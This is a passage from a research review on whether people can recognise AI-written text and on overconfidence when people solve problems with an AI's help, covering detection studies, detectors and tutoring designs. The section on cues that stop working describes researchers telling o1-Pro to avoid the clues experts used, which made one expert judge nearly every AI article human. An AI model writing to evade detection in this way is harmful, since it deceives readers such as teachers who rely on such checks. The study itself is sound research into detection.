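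Confidence showed no clear trend over the 17 pairs, so there was no sign of the beginner's bubble that Sanchez and Dunning found with their invented diseases. The researchers did not test people again later or on texts from another model, so participants may have learned only how GPT-4o writes Czech.

### Attempts to teach the skill

Earlier attempts at training had less success. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues had 780 American online workers judge five short texts each (stories, news articles or recipes). People who saw human texts mixed with ones by OpenAI's GPT-2 were right 57.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for its successor, GPT-3. In both cases, participants chose "definitely" human or "definitely" machine for about half the texts, so their confidence stayed the same while their accuracy fell to chance level.

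Clark and her co-authors then gave another 1,170 people one of three kinds of brief training before they judged GPT-3's texts. Some read instructions to look for repetition and factual errors and to ignore grammar, spelling and style. Others practised on three texts and saw the answer and an explanation after each. The rest did the same with three pairs of texts. Only practice on single texts made a reliable difference, and it raised accuracy to just 55%. Accuracy rose by about 9 percentage points for stories, 6 for recipes and 2 for news, but none of these gains was reliable on its own.

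The reasons people gave help explain why their untrained accuracy was so close to 50%. Some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human and others as a sign of a machine, and they also disagreed about formality and clarity. When people hold opposite beliefs about a cue, their errors largely cancel out in the average. The Czech readers mostly shared the same wrong belief about readability, so as a group they could fall below chance when they felt most certain.

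Three practice texts may be too few, but more feedback doesn't always help. Milička and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman in which people judged job applications and dating and Airbnb profiles, got immediate feedback, and did not improve. Feedback can only teach people to use differences that exist and that they can notice. Penn Engineering describes a large study, led by the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch, in which people did learn to tell machine-generated text from human text.

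Newer studies have found only small effects of practice. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of news texts, people became more accurate over their first 15 to 20 judgments. After about 30, they got worse and answered "fake" more often, which the researchers attributed to fatigue. Over the whole experiment, their ratings did not distinguish AI texts from human ones. *TURING* (2026) reports a learning effect of 0.1–0.2% and calls it practically negligible.

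Training has worked better with images. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 American intelligence analysts a 30-minute session on the signs of AI-generated pictures (*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*). According to Kellogg Insight's *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way* (2026), the analysts started at 73% accuracy, about the same as the general public. The session raised their accuracy by 9 percentage points, mostly because they recognised 14 points more of the real images. The training mainly reduced their suspicion of genuine pictures, and the same kind of error does the most harm when teachers judge essays. But a short text may contain no sign as obvious as the malformed hand an instructor can point to in a picture.

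### Frequent users of AI

The Czech experiment found no reliable link between how often people used AI and how well they recognised its writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, seem to have found the opposite. They paid freelancers to read English non-fiction articles, half of them written by AI, and to explain each verdict, but gave them no feedback.

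| First set of 60 articles | Four "nonexperts" | Five "experts" |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles recognised | 57% | 93% |
| Human articles mistaken for AI | 52% | 3% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 4.0 | 4.4 |

The nonexperts did little better than chance at identifying AI text but were almost as confident as the experts. They took any unusual word or a neutral tone as a sign of AI, and believed that humans make fewer grammatical mistakes than AI. The experts knew which words AI overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial", and noticed invented quotations that all sounded alike. The experts' majority verdict was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

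This looks like the Dunning–Kruger pattern, and the nonexperts did lack the knowledge to recognise their mistakes. But nine people is a very small sample, and the comparison doesn't show whether nonexperts were worse at telling their right verdicts from their wrong ones than their low skill would lead us to expect.

It is less clear than the paper's title suggests that frequent use makes people good at recognising AI text, because of how Russell and her co-authors found their experts. One of the five freelancers in their pilot study did extremely well, and that person used AI every day to edit AI-written text. They then recruited ten more people who often used AI, had experience of editing its text and worked as writers or editors. Five of the ten failed a short test of five difficult articles. A sixth passed it but scored below 90% on the full set, which left four. One of the nonexperts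 also used AI daily, but worked in finance and operations.

Five of the eleven frequent users with an editing background qualified as experts, compared with none of the other four people. With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance. The experts' skill was real, however. Although choosing people for their high scores would exaggerate their results on the first 60 articles, most of them did just as well on four new sets. The study shows that some frequent users are excellent judges, but it doesn't establish how many are or whether using AI made them so.

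The kind of use probably matters too. The Czech participants reported how often they used AI for any purpose. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day has no reason to notice its style, whereas an editor who corrects AI drafts studies hundreds of texts that she knows AI wrote, so she sees labelled examples even without being tested. The Czech result is also imprecise. Its margin of error includes the possibility that daily users had twice the odds of getting a pair right compared with people who never used AI.

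The length of the texts is another likely reason for the gap. The English articles averaged between 600 and 800 words, and the Czech texts only about 100. Suppose a reader judges each 100-word passage of a 700-word article separately and goes with the majority of her seven verdicts. If her errors are independent, the extra text has these effects:

| Accuracy on one passage | Accuracy on the whole article |
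|---|---|
| 65% (Czech readers with feedback) | 80% |
| 55% (Czech readers without feedback) | 62% |
| 43% (without feedback, when the AI text seemed easier) | 35% |

In practice the errors won't be independent, because the same cue is likely to mislead a reader throughout an article. But the calculation shows that longer texts help only people whose cues are mostly right. The nonexperts in Russell and her co-authors' study read the same long articles as the experts and still did little better than chance.

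The AI texts in the Czech experiment may also have been harder to recognise because GPT-4o had 500 words of an author's own writing to imitate, while the models in Russell and colleagues' study got little more than a headline, a subtitle and the name of the publication. However, the format of the task favoured the Czech readers, since only they could compare two texts side by side.

Language is a less convincing explanation. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026), 19 people judging texts in nine languages averaged 87.6% accuracy. The study was designed to find the upper limit of human ability, so its participants don't represent ordinary readers. Still, their results show that people can do well in languages other than English.

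### Whether software can supply the answers

A teacher could test herself by mixing essays from before ChatGPT with some she has had an AI write. Milička and colleagues say their software would be easy to adapt for this. But she couldn't use such a test to check her judgments of the essays students actually hand in. For that she needs a reliable way to know which ones AI wrote, and until recently she had none.

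Automatic detection can now provide feedback on many texts. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) asked general-purpose AI models who had written each of more than 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, also recognised 97% and flagged no human texts. General-purpose models have improved quickly at this task. In a smaller sample, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024 was right about who wrote the prose 55% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time.

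The teacher in the earlier example caught about 8 of the 20 students who had used AI and suspected 22 of the 80 who hadn't. At the rates Desai and her colleagues report, Gemini 4 Carbon would catch 19 of the 20 and wrongly flag one honest student across about 125 such groups. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well and costs $27 per 1,000 documents, or less than a dollar for a class of 30.

Those error rates may be too low for new writing. When Desai and colleagues tested the models on news articles published after the models' release, the models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the ones Pangram had classified as human. Nobody could check who had written them, so some of the flags may have been correct. Even at 5%, a model would wrongly flag 4 of the 80 honest students, far fewer than the teacher would. The very low rates also apply only to English, so a Czech teacher could not rely on them.

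Texts that a person wrote and an AI revised are harder to classify, partly because people disagree about the right answer. The benchmarks in the study counted any text that had passed through a model as AI prose, even if the model had changed only about 2% of the words, while Pangram ignores editing below a certain threshold. On texts with human ideas and AI prose, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was right about the prose 81% of the time. When Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date in such a text as a reason to think it predated AI writing, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%.

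Some writers doubt that any detector can serve as an answer key. Glessmer (2026) quotes with approval a comparison between detectors and horoscopes, which says that a student's confession does not prove the software right. This is a good point about confessions, since they come only from students who have been accused. The comparison with horoscopes is weaker, because researchers can test detectors on texts of known authorship, and the best detectors pass. The statistician Ambuj Tewari (2025) makes the more modest objection that detection tools will never be perfect and that institutions can't rely on them alone to enforce their rules. A low error rate across thousands of texts still doesn't prove that one particular student cheated.

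A detector doesn't need to be as accurate for teaching people as for punishing them, because an occasional wrong answer does a learner little harm. If a reader is right 65% of the time, the detector is right 97% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, she will appear to be right 64% of the time. A teacher who recorded her own verdict on every essay before running the detector would also learn about the AI essays she had taken for human work, unlike the manager who heard only about the lies she challenged. Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because a teacher whose detector regularly misses lightly edited AI text will come to believe that such text is human.

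Detectors that explain their verdicts could help further. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026) presents one and suggests that readers could learn from its explanations what AI text looks like. The proposal draws on earlier research in which people improved with training. The Czech readers improved without any explanations, so the extra benefit is uncertain and worth testing by comparing explanations with answers alone in the same experiment.

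### Cues that stop working

Unlike the rules of logic, the signs of AI writing change as companies release new models. Annotator 3, one of the five experts in Russell and colleagues' study, illustrates how this can affect a skilled reader. The table compares the share of AI articles that Annotator 3 recognised with the average for the other four experts.

| AI articles written by | Annotator 3 | Average of the other four experts |
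|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 93% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 93% | 95% |
| o1-Pro | 17% | 95% |
| o1-Pro, told to avoid known signs of AI | 0% | 93% |

OpenAI released o1 while the study was under way. The articles it wrote used contractions and colloquial words, which Annotator 3 took as signs of a human author. For the last set, the researchers paid the experts to list the clues they looked for and instructed o1-Pro to avoid those clues. Annotator 3 then judged almost every article to be human-written.

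The other four kept their accuracy because they relied on different clues, such as how natural the quotations sounded. The experts' average confidence fell from 4.5 to 4.2 out of 5 when o1-Pro's articles first appeared, so as a group they noticed the task had become harder. But Annotator 3, whom nobody told about the mistakes, did even worse on the next set.

Some cues can disappear almost at once. Nearly two-thirds of the articles by GPT-4o contained the name Emily or Sarah, as did 70% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one expert had noticed that certain names recur in AI text. Then o1-Pro used the names of real people instead. Cues that work for one model can also fail for another from the same period. An expert who relied heavily on typical AI words and had never used Claude mistook 30% of the human articles for AI in the set that included Claude's.

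The linguist Karolina Rudnicka told Science in Poland that people who often use chatbots borrow their expressions and sentence structures, and that each model has a recognisable style. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) cites research suggesting that human writing may be starting to resemble AI output. If so, words that were once signs of AI text will increasingly appear in people's own writing because they picked them up from chatbots.

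Tests of the skill go out of date for the same reasons. A teacher's 90% score on texts by GPT-4o may be weak evidence that she can recognise text from the models her students use now. Software has the same problem, and *Show, Don't TELL* notes that many detectors need retraining as new models appear. But a company can test a detector on a new model's output within days and correct it. The teacher will probably keep using the cues she learned, and her good score gives her a reason to trust them.

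## Judging answers produced with an AI's help

Someone who asks a chatbot to solve logic problems knows the answers came from it, but she still has to judge whether they are right. If she overestimates her score, she may have overrated the chatbot rather than herself.

### Logic problems with ChatGPT

The most direct evidence comes from two studies by Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, later published in the journal Computers in Human Behavior as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. In Study 1, 246 Americans worked through 20 logic problems from the law school admissions test with a ChatGPT window beside each question. They had to send at least one prompt per problem and rated their confidence in every answer. At the end, they estimated how many problems they had solved "using the AI".

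Participants solved 13.0 problems on average but estimated that they had solved 16.5. Nobody scored above 16, so the average estimate was higher than the best score. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7 over 100 runs, which means participants did slightly worse than they would have by copying all its answers.

Study 1 had no control group, so Fernandes and her co-authors compared its participants with the people who had solved the same problems unaided in a study by Jansen and colleagues. Study 2 added a new group without AI and offered a £0.50 bonus for an accurate estimate.

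| Group | People | Average score (of 20) | Average estimate | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with AI | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Jansen and colleagues' participants, without AI | 3,543 | 9.5 | 10.9 | 1.4 |
| Study 2, with AI | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

The two groups without AI had nearly the same scores, but the new group overestimated themselves by almost three times as much as the earlier group. The earlier group was therefore a good guide to how many problems people can solve unaided, but not to how much they overestimate themselves. In Study 2, AI help raised scores by 3.6 marks and estimates by 3.5, so overestimation barely changed.

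The title of HIIT's news item about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is misleading, because people overestimated their scores just as much without AI. This comparison calls for some caution, though. The researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI and only 5 of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly, so the remaining groups may differ in ways other than AI use.

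Biology tasks gave a similar result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices were overconfident with or without AI models, but those with the models were better calibrated.

### Whether the Dunning–Kruger pattern disappeared

Fernandes and her co-authors report that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared when people used AI. The averages from Study 1 show that low and high performers inflated their scores by different amounts, but *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) takes the finding to mean that the amounts were similar.

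| Group by score | People | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 110 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 59 | 14 | 17.4 | 3.4 |
| Third | 55 | 15 | 17.4 | 2.4 |
| Highest | 22 | 16 | 17.7 | 1.7 |

The lowest group overestimated significantly more than the highest, and the same was true in Study 2. The groups are unequal in size because so many people got the same score, probably by accepting the same answers from ChatGPT.

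The claim that the effect disappeared comes from a statistical model. In it, each person has a level of skill, θ, which determines the share of problems she solves and the share she thinks she has solved:

Share solved = Φ(θ)

Estimated share = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

The function Φ(x) gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above the middle, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. The bias b is the group's general optimism. The noise σ determines how closely estimates follow skill, and when it is above 1, estimates rise too slowly as skill increases. Fernandes and her co-authors count the Dunning–Kruger effect as present only if b is above 0 and σ is above 1. For people without AI, σ was 1.78 in the earlier group and 1.53 in Study 2. For people with AI, it was 1.01 and 1.13, neither reliably above 1.

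Putting the Study 2 values into the formula shows how much this matters in practice.

| True score (of 20) | Estimate with AI | Estimate without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11.7 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 14.2 | 13.8 |
| 13 | 16.3 | 15.4 |
| 16 | 18.1 | 17.0 |

With or without AI, someone who scores 7 overestimates their score by nearly 5 marks. Someone who scores 16 overestimates by about 2 marks with AI and 1 without it. Low scorers therefore overestimate more than high scorers in both groups, but the difference is smaller among AI users.

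AI help also weakened the pattern by narrowing the spread of scores. In Study 2, the standard deviation was 2.4 marks with AI and 3.6 without. The published correlations imply that, without AI, someone one standard deviation below the average score overestimated by 5.1 marks more than someone one standard deviation above it. With AI, the implied gap was 2.7 marks. The narrower spread accounts for more than half of that reduction, and the rest came from estimates that followed scores somewhat more closely.

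None of this tests the dual-burden account. Krueger and Mueller proposed general optimism and a weak link between estimates and scores as an alternative to it. The model also gives everyone in a group the same σ, so it can't show whether low scorers know less about their own performance than high scorers do. A low scorer in the AI group may also be a good reasoner who ignored good advice. Fernandes and her co-authors acknowledge that AI may have made people "equally skilled yet unaware of their performance".

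The confidence ratings are more relevant, because they show how well people detect their own errors. In Study 2, AI users' confidence averaged 86 out of 100 when they were right and 83 when they were wrong. For people without AI, the figures were 78 and 73. When one of a person's right answers is compared with one of their wrong ones, the right one has the higher confidence rating about 62% of the time with AI and 61% without it, counting ties as half. AI users were more confident overall, but about as good as people without AI at sensing which of their answers were wrong.

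In both groups, low scorers were no worse than high scorers at detecting their errors. This is only weak evidence against the dual-burden account, because each person answered just 20 questions, and luck alone would make people's error-detection results vary about as much as they did.

### Overrating the chatbot

In Study 1, participants estimated their score with AI, the score they would get without it, and the score the AI would get alone, both before and after the test. These estimates help to explain the overestimation.

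| Average estimate (of 20) | Before the test | After the test | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score with AI | 16.0 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| Own score without AI | 11.6 | 11.6 | about 9.5, going by other people's scores |
| The AI's score alone | 16.5 | 17.7 | 13.7 |

These participants distinguished ChatGPT's ability from their own. They thought they would have scored 5 marks lower without it, and using it did not change their opinion of their unaided ability. Their overestimation therefore doesn't fit the explanation that users take the system's ability for their own. Their largest error was overrating ChatGPT by 4 marks. Someone who expects a chatbot to get about 17 answers right, and accepts most of what it says, will naturally expect to score about 17 herself.

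People may find it harder to tell their own contribution from the AI's when nobody asks them to separate the two. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites research in which people who had searched the internet mistook what they found for their own knowledge. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), participants often misremembered whether they or an AI had come up with an idea, especially if they had used AI for only part of the work. They also overestimated how accurately they could identify the source, by 12% for ideas and 6% for the text that developed them.

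Fluent answers may also mislead people. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) argues that instant, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check their work. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues that partly supports this. Longer explanations made the 301 participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

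Fluent answers can't have created most of the overestimation in Study 1, because participants expected to score 16.0 before they had seen any. The answers may have sustained that expectation, though. Participants weren't told which answers were wrong, and their opinion of ChatGPT rose by more than a mark during the test even though it got about a third of the problems wrong.

These results fit the Bayesian account well if people's prior beliefs are about the AI as well as themselves. They also suggest that the direction of the error depends on how good the AI is. ChatGPT solved 68% of the problems in this study. If people copied the answers of a newer model that solved 19 of 20 problems, but still expected to score 16.5, they would underestimate their scores by 2.5 marks.

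Experience with AI can correct such beliefs. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students in the control group thought AI would raise their test scores by 25.5 percentage points, but the actual gain was 3.9. Students in the treated group, most of whom had used AI in an earlier session, predicted a gain of 3.0. Experience barely changed students' estimates of their own scores, which were too low in both groups.

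### People who say they know about AI

In Fernandes and colleagues' studies, participants who claimed more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and overestimated their scores more, but they scored no higher. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told HIIT that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

The relationship is weak. The correlation between technical knowledge and overestimation was .21 in Study 1 and .20 in Study 2. A correlation of that size means that in about 56% of random pairs of participants, the one who claims more knowledge will also overestimate more. The correlations were between .05 and .14 for the other two parts of the questionnaire, which covered appraising AI critically and using it in practice.

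The questionnaire also measured what people said they knew about AI. Someone who rates herself generously on everything will claim both a good understanding of AI and a high score. If that explains the link between the two, self-rated AI knowledge should predict overestimation even among people who work without AI, but the researchers didn't give that group the questionnaire.

Learning about AI may affect people differently from believing they already know about it. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students who attended a workshop on AI were about 16 percentage points less likely than others to accept the software's suggested prompts. They also judged the AI's answers more accurately, particularly when the prompts were specific.

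### Ignoring good advice

Overconfidence could also lead people to rely too little on an AI, and He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) concluded in *Knowing About Knowing* that it does. They had 249 people answer logic questions, see an AI's advice and then decide whether to change their answers. The advice was right on four of the six questions. When it differed from their own answer, people who overestimated their scores adopted it 32% of the time, compared with 53% for those who estimated their scores correctly.

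Rejecting good advice could also make people appear to overestimate themselves, because they estimated their final scores, which depended on whether they had taken the advice. Suppose two people both expect to get 4 of 6 right. One accepts a good suggestion and scores 4, while the other rejects it and scores 3. The second counts as overestimating herself, even though both expected the same score.

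He and his co-authors also gave some participants a tutorial that showed the right answers to four problems and explained their mistakes. Among people whose first estimates had been wrong, the average error then fell from 1.7 marks to 1.1. But among those who had first underestimated themselves, accuracy at the task fell from 73% to 55%. The researchers suggest that learning how well they had done made these people feel superior to the AI.

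Regression to the mean could explain much of both results. The analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was correct, so the average error had room to fall but little room to grow. People who score higher than they expected have often been lucky, so they tend to score lower next time, with or without a tutorial. When He et al. compared everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who didn't, they found no reliable difference in accuracy on the later questions.

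Few people in Fernandes and colleagues' first study seem to have trusted AI too little. About 59% said they relied on it heavily, and roughly three-quarters of all prompts were close copies of the questions.

### Koch's proposal

In a March 2026 paper, Koch proposes that AI separates four things that usually go together: the output a person produces, her understanding, her calibration and her self-assessment. On this view, AI improves output much more than understanding, and people judge themselves by the output, so their calibration gets worse or fails to improve. Koch therefore disagrees with the common assumption that AI simply strengthens the Dunning–Kruger effect. The paper synthesizes other people's studies and contains no new data.

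The best-supported claim is that AI can improve people's output without improving their understanding. Koch cites a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with almost 1,000 students. Those who practised with a chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better during practice, but 17% worse than a control group on a later test without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people worked on 11 fraction problems with GPT-5 available and then three more without it. On those three, they did worse and gave up more readily than people who had never had the AI.

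The claim that people judge themselves by their output is less well supported. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bastani's students did not recognise that their performance had declined, which fits the claim. But Koch's central evidence comes from Fernandes and her co-authors, whose participants raised their estimates of the score they got *with* AI, not of the score they would get alone. These participants had a fairly good idea of how much they depended on ChatGPT.

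Koch also illustrates the proposal with a chart in which AI widens the gap between performance and self-assessment. The gap does widen if we compare Study 1 with the earlier group, but not if we use the control group from Study 2. The experiments therefore support his weaker claim, that calibration does not improve, better than the claim that it gets worse.

### Attempts to improve people's judgment

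Daniela Fernandes told HIIT that chatbots could make users confront gaps in their understanding by asking them to explain their reasoning. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared a standard chatbot with three designs meant to make people think harder. Participants with the standard chatbot felt they understood a lot but learned the least. A design called "future-self explanations" produced the closest match between how much people thought they understood and how much they did, but it required more mental effort. Guided hints produced the most learning. The study had 85 participants and four versions, so each result rests on about 20 people.

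Guidance also helped in *Beyond Access* (2026), a study of statistics students who rated their understanding and then took a test without help.

| Share of students | No AI | Unrestricted AI | Guided AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 33% | 19% | 21% |
| Well calibrated | 33% | 39% | 43% |
| Underconfident | 33% | 42% | 36% |

Students with unrestricted AI were more likely to underrate than overrate themselves. Perhaps, like Fernandes and colleagues' participants, they realised that the AI had done some of the work.

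Maier and colleagues tried to change how people use AI without restricting it. They had 704 people practise fractions, most of them with an assistant that offered guidance and gave complete answers only on request. Between problems, some participants saw feedback on how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved the odds that they would request a complete answer and raised their odds of solving problems on a later test without AI by about 50%. Awarding points for using less help had no detectable effect.

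The feedback did not make people's self-assessments more accurate, and all the groups slightly underestimated themselves. The feedback covered how they were using the AI, not which of their answers were right. People can apparently learn to use AI better without getting better at judging their own performance.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some displays of the AI's uncertainty lowered people's confidence in their final answers from 4.25 out of 5 to as low as 3.96. But confidence fell about as much when the AI was right as when it was wrong. Such displays could help people who are too sure of everything, but they wouldn't help them find the answers they need to check.
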